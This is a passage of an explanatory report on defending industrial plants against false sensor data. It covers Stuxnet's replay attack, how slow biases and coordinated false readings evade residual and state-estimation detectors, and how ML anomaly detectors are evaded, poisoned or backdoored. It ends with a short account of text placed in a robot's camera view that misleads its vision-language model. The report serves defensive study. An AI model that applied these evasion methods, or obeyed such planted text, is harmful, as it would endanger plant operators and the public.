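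A fixed delay and a simple replay have the same formula, ỹ(t) = y(t − τ), where the false reading ỹ at time t is the true reading from τ seconds earlier. An attacker usually uses a replay to hide the current state of the process with unrelated earlier readings, while the purpose of a delay is to make the controller react too late to real changes.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known case in which recorded normal readings hid damaging commands. It was malicious software that targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride gas about a thousand times per second. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructed the attack from its code and from what outsiders knew about the plant. Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete design whose rotors often broke, so its engineers added a protection system. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves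 isolated it from its cascade, a group of 164 centrifuges joined by pipes. Isolating several at once raised the pressure in the others, so each stage of the cascade also had an exhaust valve to release excess gas.

The first version of Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges through this protection system. According to Symantec, a security company, it was in development by November 2005 and had been released by November 2007. The malicious code ran on the PLCs that controlled the valves and intercepted signals between the plant's own program and that program's inputs and outputs. Most of the time it passed the signals through unchanged. When certain process conditions occurred together, it recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds and then played the recording in a loop.

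The plant's program kept running on the recorded values, which also went to the control-room screens and any software alarms. The program's commands no longer affected the valves. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* adds that the code blocked operators' own attempts to change the valves. The staff would therefore have lost both view and control, with no sign of it on their screens.

While the recording played, the code closed the valves that normally let gas out of the cascades. Gas kept flowing in, so the pressure rose. The exhaust valves should then have opened despite the recording, because each had its own small pressure controller. Langner thinks, though he is not certain, that the attackers changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers treated any pressure as normal. If so, the attackers sent false readings to the local controllers as well as replaying the recording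 to the main program and the operators.

The attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once by letting the pressure rise until the gas solidified, but their code monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped before that happened. Langner infers that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early so that the engineers would blame their own equipment. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) likewise suggests that the attack could damage many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious. It notes that the code closed valves in only six of the 18 cascades in a module, for reasons that remain unclear.

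From 2009 a simpler version changed the rotors' speed. It ran them about a third too fast for 15 minutes, then roughly a month later slowed them almost to a standstill and sped them up again over 50 minutes. As a rotor speeds up or slows down, it vibrates briefly at certain speeds and can break each time. During these episodes the malicious code suspended the plant's own control program. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) points out that if this program also handled emergency shutdown, operators who noticed something wrong could not have stopped the machines safely.

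The two main analyses disagree about how this second version hid itself. According to Symantec, it recorded the normal speeds and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet and says only the valve attack replayed recordings. In his account, the monitoring software read the rotor speed from the PLC's memory, and once the control program stopped updating that memory, the last normal value stayed there. Healthy rotors turn at constant speed, so a frozen number looked right. Either way, the screens would have shown normal speeds. The valve replay is less contested. Langner published it in November 2010, and Langner (2011) noted that Symantec's February 2011 update confirmed it.

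The Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet in June 2010. Stuxnet had spread through local networks and USB sticks, which could carry it to machines with no internet connection. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September, roughly 60% of them in Iran. According to Langner, high-ranking American officials later boasted about the operation to the New York Times.

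Stuxnet's code is strong evidence of its makers' intent but weaker evidence of its effects. Nobody outside the plant knows how many PLCs it infected or how many centrifuges it broke. Langner estimates that it set the enrichment programme back by two years, but he accepts that the problems inspectors recorded at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause.

He also mentions that the attackers could not falsify the sound of the machines. A whole cascade sounds different as it slows from full speed almost to a stop, and staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

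### Comparing each reading with a prediction

A computer can make a similar check if it knows how the process should behave. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, reviewed the methods, which mostly come from decades of work on equipment faults. A model predicts the next reading ŷ, and the detector subtracts the prediction from the reading y that arrives:

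r = y − ŷ.

The difference r is the residual. The simplest detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold in either direction.

Suppose a detector at the tank receives a reading every 10 seconds. While the pump runs, the level rises 10 mm between readings, so the detector predicts the last reported level plus 10 mm. It raises an alarm when the residual, the difference between the reading and the prediction, exceeds 20 mm. A sudden bias of 1.5 m sets off the alarm at once. If an attacker instead increases the bias by 10 mm at every reading, the reported level stays constant while the tank fills. Each residual is only 10 mm, so the alarm does not go off.

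A cumulative sum catches errors that are small but persistent. It adds up the residuals, after subtracting a tolerated error b from each:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b).

Here k is the sample number, and S starts at zero. The tolerance b has to be larger than the average residual in normal operation, or S would climb even without an attack. If b is 2 mm, the frozen level adds 8 mm to S at every sample. S reaches 8, 16 and then 24 mm, so an alarm set to sound when S exceeds 20 mm goes off after 30 seconds.

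The detector in this example uses the pump command as well as past readings. A model based on past readings alone would not flag a level that stays at 5 m, because levels often stay constant. Urbina and colleagues found in their experiments that including the commands in the model improves attack detection, and that tests that combine deviations over time, such as the cumulative sum, outperform tests that check each moment separately. When engineers cannot describe the physics in equations, they can train a model on past data instead, but an attacker can then try to mislead that model.

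The detector also needs readings that the attacker has not replaced. Urbina and colleagues criticise published methods for leaving such assumptions unstated. A monitor on the supervisory network, above the PLCs, compares the values the PLCs send with predicted values, so it works only if the PLCs send the true readings. At Natanz, it would have received the 21-second recording. A monitor on the cable between the sensors and the PLC would have received the real values, unless the attackers had also tampered with the sensors.

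### A slow bias in the tank

The cumulative sum can also miss attacks, because S stays at zero if the attacker keeps every residual at or below b. In an example with the same detector, b = 2 mm and no sensor noise, the fill begins with an empty tank, and the attacker makes the reading fall behind the true level by an extra 1 mm at each sample.

The reported level rises 9 mm per sample instead of 10. The detector predicts each reading from the last reported one and never compares a reading with the true level. Each prediction therefore already includes the earlier errors, and the size of every residual stays at 1 mm. After 889 samples the reported level passes 8 m and the PLC stops the pump, by which time the true level is about 8.9 m.

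At 2 mm per sample, the reported level rises only 8 mm with each sample and takes 1,000 samples to reach 8 m, by which time the liquid is at the rim.

| Bias added per sample | Time until the display shows 8 m | True level at that moment | Liquid pumped in | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 s | 8.0 m | 400 m³ | 0 |
| 1 mm | 8,890 s | 8.9 m | 444.5 m³ | 0 |
| 2 mm | 10,000 s | 10.0 m | 500 m³ | 0 |

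In the last case, the separate interlock should cut off the pump when the actual level reaches 9 m, though the display shows 7.2 m. An operator who trusts the display might think the interlock is faulty. In the 1 mm case, the interlock doesn't act because the level stops just short of 9 m, so the attacker uses up nearly the whole safety margin without setting off any alarm.

A growing delay can produce the same result. If the first reading arrives one second late and each later reading lags by one more second, the reported level also falls behind by 1 mm per sample.

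Noise in real readings helps the defender a little because it uses up part of the tolerance, so an attacker who adds a bias to those readings has less than 2 mm to work with. An attacker who invents the readings can leave out the noise and use the whole tolerance, but someone may notice that the line is suspiciously smooth.

Comparing the level with the total inflow exposes both attacks. The pump delivers 0.05 m³ per second, so after 8,890 seconds it has delivered 444.5 m³, but a level of 8 m accounts for only 400 m³. In the second case, 100 m³ is missing, a fifth of the tank. The small errors add up in this check because it starts from the beginning of the fill, not from the last reported level.

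The operator can also apply the check during the fill. A flow meter that is off by 1% would cause an apparent error of 80 mm over an 8 m fill, so the check might tolerate 100 mm. The slower bias exceeds this after about 1,000 seconds and the faster one after about 500, when the tank holds no more than a metre of liquid. The check needs a flow reading that the attacker cannot change, and a meter on the outlet if liquid can leave during the fill. A leak would also look like an attack.

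### False readings that agree with one another

An attacker who can also alter the flow reading can make the two measurements match. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) proves a general version of this for systems with hundreds of meters.

A grid's control centre cannot measure every quantity it needs. It estimates some of them, such as the voltage angles at different points in the grid, from a larger number of meter readings. In the simplified linear model that the proof uses,

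z = Hx + e.

The list z holds the meter readings, x holds the unknown quantities and e holds the measurement errors. The matrix H describes how much each unknown quantity affects each meter, which depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W gives accurate meters more weight. It then works out what the meters should read if x̂ were correct, which is Hx̂, and raises an alarm if the overall size of the residual z − Hx̂ exceeds a threshold.

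Now the attacker picks any false change c in the unknown quantities and adds a = Hc to the readings. Putting z + Hc into the formula for the estimate gives x̂ + c, because the matrices in front of Hc cancel H and leave c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The residual does not change, however large c is, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too. This happens because the attacker has sent exactly the readings the grid would produce if its state were x + c. Comparing these readings with one another cannot show which state is true.

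Suppose a computer estimates the tank's level from two measurements, the level sensor's reading and the total inflow divided by the tank's cross-section. Each measures the level directly, so H is a column of two ones, and with equal weights the best estimate is their average. At a true level of 9 m, both show 9 m. If an attacker lowers only the sensor reading by 1 m, the estimate is 8.5 m and the two residuals are −0.5 and +0.5 m. If the attacker also lowers the inflow measurement by 1 m, by changing the flow record from 450 to 400 m³, the estimate is 8 m and both residuals are zero.

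Liu and colleagues tested the method in simulations of standard test grids. In the largest, which had 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount needed to tamper with only 10 meters in most cases. So few can be enough because each point in a grid directly affects only the meters around it, so most entries in Hc are zero.

The attacker has to know H and control every meter whose entry in Hc is not zero. In an extended version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) stress that this is difficult. Maintenance and breakdowns often change the grid's layout, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in protected substations. The linear model is inaccurate for large grids, so false readings built from it may have limited effect there. Experienced staff might also notice that something is wrong, and the harm depends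 on how they use the estimate.

Later research has removed some of these reasons for reassurance. Urbina and colleagues report that other researchers confirmed that the attack works on software the energy industry uses, and the extended paper cites a follow-up attack that works with the more accurate non-linear model and needs less knowledge. *SAGE*, by Biehler, Zhong and Shi, seems to overstate the case when it states that estimators designed to withstand bad data have since become widespread and nullify attacks on state estimation. Such an estimator can reject false readings when accurate ones contradict them, but here the attacker alters every reading that could contradict the false ones.

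A defender can still make the attack impossible by protecting the right meters. If even one reading that depends on c is left unaltered, the false readings no longer agree with it. Urbina and colleagues cite work on choosing which meters to protect first when the budget can't cover all of them. At the tank, a flow meter with its own cable to the detector would be enough.

### Measuring a detector by what it lets through

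Researchers have often scored detectors by the share of attacks they catch and the number of false alarms they raise. The share caught depends heavily on which attacks the researchers tried. A detector that catches every sudden jump of 1.5 m in a reading may miss every slow bias, and an attacker who knows this will choose the slow bias.

Urbina and colleagues propose a different measure, which assumes that the attacker knows the detector and stays just below its threshold. They ask how far such an attacker can push the physical process, and how many false alarms the operators must accept to keep that distance small. For the tank, the cumulative sum with b = 2 mm allows an error of 2 m by the time the display shows 8 m. The inflow check, with its tolerance of 100 mm, allows 0.1 m, so the pump stops at 8.1 m at the latest. Halving b to 1 mm would limit the cumulative sum's error to 0.9 m, but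 if the sensor's normal fluctuations average 1.5 mm, S would climb during every ordinary fill and the alarm would keep sounding.

An earlier study of a chemical reactor, which Urbina and colleagues describe, examined whether an attacker could raise the tank pressure above the safe limit of 3,000 kPa without being detected. When an alarm went off, the controller used a model of the process instead of its sensor readings. A false alarm would trigger the same response, so the study also tested whether that response could itself drive the pressure over the limit.

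Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues measured how much a conservation law restricts an undetected attacker who falsifies pedestrian counts. People don't appear or vanish at a street junction, except by using doors and stations, just as liquid doesn't vanish from the tank. Adding this rule to the detector reduced the largest error an attacker could cause in the estimated flows by 54% when the attacker controlled one counter, but by only 19% when the attacker controlled a third of them. These percentages don't carry over to industry, because the counters covered just 1.18% of the walkable street segments, far sparser coverage than a plant would normally have. In a plant, too, the rule probably helps less as the attacker controls more sensors, since fewer accurate readings remain to expose the false ones. Their paper also cites research on water networks in which attacks that obeyed the conservation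 laws continued for long periods, even though the attacker knew only about the targeted sensors.

Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, derived guaranteed limits on both false alarms and missed attacks for a detector that compares each state with the states just before it. In their experiments, it performed about as well as a cumulative-sum test. However, the false-alarm guarantee covers attackers who act intermittently, and the missed-attack guarantee holds only when the false signal exceeds a certain strength. The slow bias at the tank is weak and present in every sample, so quite possibly neither guarantee covers it.

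### Watermarking the control signal

Watermarking changes the process slightly, whereas the methods described so far only observe it. The controller adds a small, secret, random variation to its commands, and the detector checks that the readings respond to it. Foo Kune and colleagues suggested a check based on the same principle, pausing an actuator to see whether the reading reacts, but a random variation can run all the time and is harder to anticipate.

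At the tank, the controller could run the pump 10% faster or slower than usual, choosing at random each minute. The level would then rise by either 66 or 54 mm per minute, while the average filling rate stayed the same. A recording of yesterday's fill would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching today's pattern for 10 minutes. The check would also expose readings delayed by several minutes, because their pattern would lag behind the pump's.

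Checking for the pattern does little against a slow bias. If the attacker subtracts 1 mm from the rise at each sample, the reported level goes up by 60 or 48 mm per minute. The two rates still differ by 12 mm per minute, so the pattern is still there, and the tank would also need the inflow check.

Watermarking also has drawbacks. The tank's owner would need a pump with adjustable speed. In a process that runs best at one exact temperature or pressure, every deliberate deviation wastes some energy or product, and Urbina and colleagues doubt that plant owners will like accepting these losses just to test their sensors. They point out that some commands already vary a great deal, such as those to power-station generators that follow changing demand. An observer can use these natural variations without disturbing the process. Watermarking doesn't work on systems that take no commands, and Mogollon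 Gutierrez and colleagues rule it out for pedestrian counters for this reason. Das and colleagues also caution that one leading watermark test assumes a particular kind of noise and a particular model of the attack.

The random variation also has to stay secret. An intruder who can read the pump commands can calculate the readings they should produce and send those, so the false readings contain the correct watermark. Biehler and colleagues call this a "covert attack". Code inside the PLC, where Stuxnet ran, could read every command the PLC issued. To detect such an intruder, the variation would have to be added between the PLC and the pump, and a separate computer would have to compare it with readings taken straight from the sensor.

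## Misleading the machine-learning models that monitor a plant

The inflow check at the tank works because an engineer knows that 50 m³ of liquid raises the level by 1 m. A water-treatment plant or refinery has many more sensors, and perhaps nobody has written down how all their readings depend on one another. Engineers can instead train a model on past readings. An attacker can choose inputs that make the model give a wrong output (evasion), corrupt the data it learns from (data poisoning) or plant a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present (a backdoor).

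### How a model learns what is normal

Plants have long records of normal operation and very few of attacks, so engineers usually train an anomaly detector on normal readings alone. One common type is the autoencoder, a neural network that takes in a set of readings and tries to reproduce them. Training adjusts the network until it reproduces normal readings closely. It does worse on readings that break the usual pattern, and the detector raises an alarm when the average squared error,

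ε = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) ÷ n,

exceeds a threshold. Here n is the number of readings and each d is the difference between a reading and its reproduction. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, describe a detector whose threshold is higher than 99.5% of the errors on its training data. It averages the error over several time steps, so that a brief fluctuation does not set it off.

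Suppose a detector at the tank receives the level reading and the level that the total inflow should have produced. In normal fills the two are equal. An attacker lowers the level reading to 6.5 m when the inflow corresponds to 8 m. If the detector has learned only that the two values should match, it reproduces both as their average, 7.25 m. Each is off by 0.75 m, so ε is 0.5625 m². The earlier inflow check's tolerance of 100 mm corresponds to a threshold of 0.0025 m², so the alarm goes off.

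This example is a small case of principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the directions in which normal readings vary together and measures how far a new reading lies from them. Engineers had established PCA in process control by the early 1990s, according to *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026). Neural networks can also learn curved relations and patterns that develop over time.

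Another type of detector uses a trained network instead of physical equations to predict the next readings from earlier ones, then calculates residuals. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from earlier steps in a sequence. Their detector took a cumulative sum of each sensor's residuals over 10 time steps.

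### From a wrong output to the machinery

Plants also use predictive-maintenance models, which estimate the condition of a part from signals such as temperature and vibration so that technicians can repair it before it fails. Other models estimate a quantity that no sensor measures directly, such as the size of a crack inside a metal wall. Errors in these models affect the machinery in different ways.

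| Model and error | Possible consequence at the tank | What could still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector raises no alarm during an attack | The pump runs on past 8 m and nobody investigates | The interlock at 9 m |
| Anomaly detector raises many false alarms | Staff interrupt fills needlessly, then start to ignore the alarms | A higher threshold, which misses more attacks |
| Maintenance model rates a worn pump as healthy | The manager postpones the repair and the pump fails in use | A technician who notices the wear |
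| Estimating model gives too low a level | A PLC that uses the estimate keeps the pump running | A direct measurement of the level |

Misleading a detector so that it raises no alarm gives an attacker time, but the attacker still needs a false reading or command to cause damage. A wrong maintenance forecast can cause damage without any further intrusion, because the part is already wearing out.

The hydraulic-rig experiments by Chebolu and colleagues show how an attacker could cause such a forecast. Their models rated the condition of a cooler, a valve, a pump and an accumulator, which stores fluid under pressure. In 5.1% to 7.3% of cases, data altered only to avoid the anomaly detector made a model rate a part as healthier than it was. The share rose to between 11.9% and 16.9% when the changes also took the forecast into account, though the detector typically flagged about half of these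 attacks.

The same sensors can strongly affect one forecast and barely affect another. When the researchers altered one temperature channel and one vibration channel, the accumulator forecast shifted more than 100 times as far as the cooler forecast. To decide which sensors to protect, an owner therefore has to consider what each model uses them for.

### Evasion with a few false sensors

Zizzo and colleagues tested evasion on data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore with six treatment stages. The data cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, some of which aimed to overflow tanks or burst pipes. The researchers counted these as 34 because two pairs ran back to back. Their detector caught 24 of the 34 when it monitored 12 sensors. The researchers hid 23 of those 24 by altering the data the detector received from an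 average of 2.87 sensors. When the detector monitored 26 sensors and actuators, it caught 29 attacks, and the researchers hid 27 of them by altering the data from an average of 3.74 sensors and actuators.

Altering a few sensors could hide an attack because the network predicts each reading from all the earlier ones, so a false value on one sensor changes the predictions for others. In an attack that aimed to drain a tank, altering the data from one level sensor silenced the alarms on four sensors. The slow bias at the tank exploits a similar weakness. Attacks that disturb more of the plant are harder to hide. Hiding an attack that showed up on fewer than six sensors required altering an average of 1.4 sensors, compared with 5.63 for attacks that showed up on six or more.

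Replay needs much wider access. Erba and colleagues found that it hid attacks poorly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the monitored features. With less control, it raised more alarms because the old readings did not fit the current ones. In the SWaT tests, replay required an average of 10.26 of the 26 sensors and actuators.

Erba and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew almost nothing about the detector. The attacker recorded normal traffic and trained a separate autoencoder on it, which turned abnormal readings into normal-looking ones within milliseconds. The altered readings misled detectors based on autoencoders, LSTMs and convolutional networks. Changing a detector's design therefore gives limited protection, because every good detector for a plant has to learn much the same relations between its sensors.

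On data from a water-distribution testbed called WADI, manipulating 4 of 82 sensors cut the detector's recall, the share of attack readings it flags, from 0.68 to 0.12. The researchers also ran their attacks live on an industrial testbed.

### Attacks on timing

Two 2026 studies examined attackers who change the timing of messages. In one of them, *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They trained two agents to delay messages in a liquid-mixing plant, one choosing when to interfere and the other choosing which messages to hold back. The agents earned rewards for disturbing the process and staying undetected. After training the agents in simulation, the researchers tested them on a physical testbed with two reservoirs and a mixing tank.

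Five neural detectors identified random delays with recall between 84% and 99%. When agents that knew nothing about the detectors interfered slowly, recall fell to about 70%, and only about half of the alarms were correct. When the agents had full knowledge of the detectors, recall was at most 0.1%.

The physical effects were modest. In a validation run, the setting used in the main experiments reduced throughput by 4.1% and made the actuators cycle 7.9% more. This could wear out valves early and spoil batches, but it is much less severe than bursting a tank. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to work less well on fast motion control and safety loops, where a delay of milliseconds may be noticeable. They did not test detectors based on fixed physical rules, such as the tank's inflow check.

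In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) studied detectors that monitor network traffic instead of process readings. These detectors usually group messages into time windows and calculate statistics for each. For example, a detector that flags any minute with more than 15 messages would catch a burst of 20 within one minute, but would miss it if 10 fell on each side of the boundary between two minutes. The attackers in the study shifted the timing of their messages slightly, within the traffic's normal variation, and never queried the detector.

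This worked on two datasets and against three kinds of model, but only where the malicious traffic contained enough messages to redistribute. Other kinds of attack were almost as easy to detect as before. An attacker who could query the detector repeatedly had more success, but operators may notice the queries.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning corrupts a model before it is put into use, unlike evasion, which leaves the model unchanged. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, point out that this can happen by accident. Someone may forget to label an attack in the plant's records, or merge two exports incorrectly, and the detector then learns to treat the attack as normal. An intruder who can edit the historian could cause the same error deliberately.

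The researchers trained 11 detectors on SWaT data and contaminated the training set with random attack readings, attack readings that resembled normal ones, or noise added to normal readings. The contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training data. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows seven of the detectors.

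| Detector | What it treats as abnormal | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | A sequence it reproduces badly | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | A reading in a sparser region than its neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder | A single set of readings it reproduces badly | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | A reading far from its fifth-closest training example | 0.848 | 0.648 |
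| One-class support vector machine | A reading outside a learned boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | A reading far from the usual directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | A reading that random splits quickly separate from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Random attack readings equal to 1% of the clean data reduced the LSTM autoencoder's score from 0.881 to about 0.44 and the nearest-neighbour detector's from 0.848 to about 0.335. At the tank, five archived readings that pair a level of 6.5 m with an inflow of 400 m³ would be enough for the nearest-neighbour detector to classify the next such pair as normal. PCA summarises all the readings together, so a few bad ones hardly affect it. Noise had little effect on any detector, though the researchers tested it at only one strength.

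Some of these losses may be larger than a real attacker could achieve, because the injected readings came from the same four days of attacks as the test readings, and perhaps often from the same attack. For the LSTM autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues drew the injected readings from a random part of the attack data but tested the detector on the second half of the attack period, so some test readings may have been in its training set. The stable results may not hold in a real plant either. The researchers added existing readings without optimising them against any detector, and they cite earlier research in which more deliberate poisoning distorted PCA. They also set every alarm threshold with clean, labelled data, which an owner with a corrupted historian may not have.

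### A backdoor in a structural monitoring model

A backdoored model works normally until its trigger appears, so it is harder to catch than a poisoned detector, which may perform badly enough for its owner to notice. Researchers at CEA-List, a French technology institute, built a backdoored model for structural health monitoring, which uses sensors to find defects in rails, bridges and industrial equipment. *SHM*, an account on the institute's website, describes a metal plate with piezoelectric sensors, which convert vibrations into voltages. A neural network used their signals to estimate the position and size of defects in the plate.

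The researchers trained the network to give a wrong answer when the signals contained a certain pattern, which could be produced by placing an object on the plate. With the object present, the network could rate a critical defect as harmless. The attack worked in more than 80% of the physical tests and more than 90% of the digital ones, and the network's performance on normal data did not change. Engineers who relied on a model like this to inspect the tank's wall might leave a growing crack unrepaired.

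The physical trigger was harder to get working because the object and the defect both alter the signals, and each can change the other's effect. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem in image models, where backdoors were far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance differed from the training examples. But *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports successful attacks using everyday objects that were already in the training photographs, and the leading defences of the time consistently failed to stop them.

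CEA-List calls its experiment the first of its kind worldwide. The evidence is still thin, since the website doesn't give the number of trials or the sizes of the defects. The researchers presented preliminary results at a workshop in September 2025 and have since extended them for a conference paper. They tested a plate in a laboratory, and a bridge or a tank full of liquid would transmit vibrations differently. An attacker would need to corrupt the model's training and also put an object on the structure, where an inspector might see it. A dishonest supplier could corrupt the training without entering the plant. A backdoor in a model that controls a robot would be more direct, because the model's wrong output would move the robot.

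CEA-List is still developing defences. An inspection that does not use the model, such as a technician's own ultrasonic test, could reveal a crack the model missed.

### Whether attackers could do this in a real plant

Zizzo and colleagues gave their attacker a copy of the detector, an accurate model of the plant and control of several data streams. Few intruders have all three. Stuxnet's makers knew their target in detail, but they put great effort into a single plant. Erba and colleagues describe a more feasible attack that doesn't require a copy of the detector, but the attacker still has to record normal operation, falsify the right readings and disturb the process by some other means.

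Physical constraints also narrow the attacker's choices. A liquid level cannot jump 3 m in a second, and a pump that is off should produce no flow. These rules defeat simple replay, but an attacker can learn them from the same data the defender uses. Unpredictable sensor noise is another obstacle, and it caused all three failures to hide an attack in the SWaT tests. The tests are therefore good evidence that a well-informed intruder can defeat such detectors, but little evidence of how often one will try.

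Critics also object that flawed benchmarks make detectors look better than they are. Many researchers use "point adjustment", which counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. A detector that flags one of an attack's 600 readings gets credit for all 600. *PhaseNet++* (2026) declines to use this method. Normal conditions in SWaT also changed between the training days and the attack days. Zizzo and colleagues criticise studies that concealed this change by rescaling the test data with its own statistics, which a detector in operation could not know in advance.

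Scores also depend on the dataset. A detector in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) scored an F1 of 0.832 on SWaT but only 0.615 on WADI. WADI contains 15 attack periods, and in three of them the false signal is smaller than the normal noise. Attacks are also far more common in such data than in an ordinary plant, so false alarms make up a smaller share of a detector's alerts. In the SWaT data that Ozbek and colleagues used, attacks make up 12% of the readings. At the tank, with a reading every 10 seconds, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal readings would raise about 86 false alarms a day.

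Blakely compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real facility that uses liquid sodium. He added the same kinds of artificial disturbance to recordings from both and allowed false alarms on 0.1% of normal readings, or about nine a day at the sodium facility. In the simulation, with moderately severe disturbances, classical statistical methods detected every instance of six of the seven kinds. Neural methods detected at least 89% of instances for two kinds. Detection rates were lower on the real facility's data, by varying amounts, and the neural methods did worst.

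The detectors that did better in the simulation also tended to do better on the real data. A simulation can therefore help an owner choose a detector, but it cannot show how many attacks the detector will catch. Blakely's disturbances stayed within each sensor's permitted range but did not adapt to the detectors, so a more skilled attacker could evade detection more often.

The criticism of benchmarks weakens the case for relying on detectors but doesn't make attacks less worrying. Even on SWaT, the 12-sensor detector that Zizzo and colleagues built missed 10 of the 34 attacks before anyone tried to hide them.

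### Defences that researchers have tested

A detector is harder to evade if it receives the same signals as the PLC. The attackers in the studies by Zizzo and Erba could send false data to the detector without affecting the PLC. Zizzo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the attacker could not do this, so the same false readings had to both mislead the detector and cause the physical damage. That study found no effective attack, even though its attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and could predict every future state of the plant.

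A second detector can catch some attacks designed for the first. When Zizzo and colleagues trained a new copy of their detector on the same data, the copy caught 5 of the 23 attacks they had hidden from the 12-sensor version and 12 of the 27 they had hidden from the larger one. An attacker who knows about both copies could try to evade them together. *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba, 2023) combines several detectors as a countermeasure.

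Owners can also choose a detector that tolerates bad training data. In tests by Ozbek and colleagues, PCA scored about 0.07 lower on F1 than the LSTM autoencoder when the data were clean, but far higher after contamination. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 for the autoencoder, so an owner could retrain it often from checked records.

Researchers disagree about training detectors on simulated attacks. Pasikhani and colleagues propose using their agents to generate the training examples. Erba and colleagues argue that such training does not suit a detector that learns only from normal operation, since it has no examples of attacks. An owner with a good testbed could produce attack examples, but the detector might then recognise only the tactics in those examples.

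Checking the sensors themselves is expensive, so Chebolu and colleagues tested ways to decide which to check first. They ranked combinations of sensors by how far an attacker could shift a forecast without alerting the detector. Simulated attacks had confirmed a weakness in 94 of the 680 test cases. The first 10 checks in ranked order typically found four of these weaknesses, compared with none for 10 checks in random order. A simpler ranking, by how strongly the forecast responds to each combination, also found four.

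## Misleading AI models that control robots and processes

The models that monitor a plant mostly inform people, but other models issue commands themselves. One model might recommend the level at which the tank's operator should stop the pump. If it recommended 11 m, the operator would know the tank is only 10 m high and ignore the recommendation. Another model might set the pump's speed every second. Nobody can review 3,600 commands an hour, so a command based on false data reaches the pump unless another device blocks it.

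Human approval blurs the distinction between models that advise and models that control, because an operator who has approved a thousand sensible commands may approve the next one without reading it. An engineer can also turn an advisory model into a controller by connecting its output to a PLC, without changing the model.

### Where models already control machinery

A controller trained with reinforcement learning already runs part of a chemical plant. In March 2023, the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company ENEOS Materials announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. The controller adjusts valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Yokogawa had tested it at the plant for 35 days in early 2022. The adoption is good evidence that a plant owner will let a learned model move valves, but it doesn't show that the practice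 is common.

Agents based on language models mostly work in business networks, further from the physical process. Their owners can give them access to work orders, data historians or controller settings, and each permission brings them closer to controlling equipment such as valves.

Most industrial robots still repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. A newer approach uses a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and natural-language instructions into robot movements. According to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, developers of humanoid robots for factories and homes are building language models into their machines so people can instruct them in ordinary speech. Companies such as Figure AI have demonstrated this, but the technology is still young.

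### From an image and an instruction to a motor command

Suppose someone asks a robot to slice an apple on a chopping board. In one common design, a language model first writes a plan: find the apple, put it on the board, find the knife, pick it up, cut the apple. Other software locates each object in the camera image, works out a path for the gripper and converts the path into joint angles. Motor controllers then adjust the current in each motor until the joints reach those angles.

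A vision-language-action model replaces most of these steps with a single network, which computes

(a₁, a₂, …, a_H) = π(image, instruction).

Here π is the trained network and each a is a small movement of the arm and gripper. One model produces eight movements at a time. The robot carries them out, the camera takes a new image, and the network computes the next movements. In this control loop, the network replaces the PLC's program.

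Some networks calculate these numbers directly. Others pick each number from 256 possible values, much as a language model picks its next word. Flow-matching models start with random noise and refine it into a movement over several steps.

When a model writes out a plan for the robot, people can read it before the robot moves and see that a step is wrong. A vision-language-action model outputs a stream of numbers instead, and a dangerous movement may look much like a harmless one until the arm gets close to something.

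### Text in the camera's view

A robot's vision-language model reads any text its camera captures, including text an attacker has placed in the scene. The same network processes this text and the operator's instruction, and it has no reliable way to tell them apart. An attacker needs no electronics to mislead the robot this way, unlike someone who sends false echoes to a lidar.

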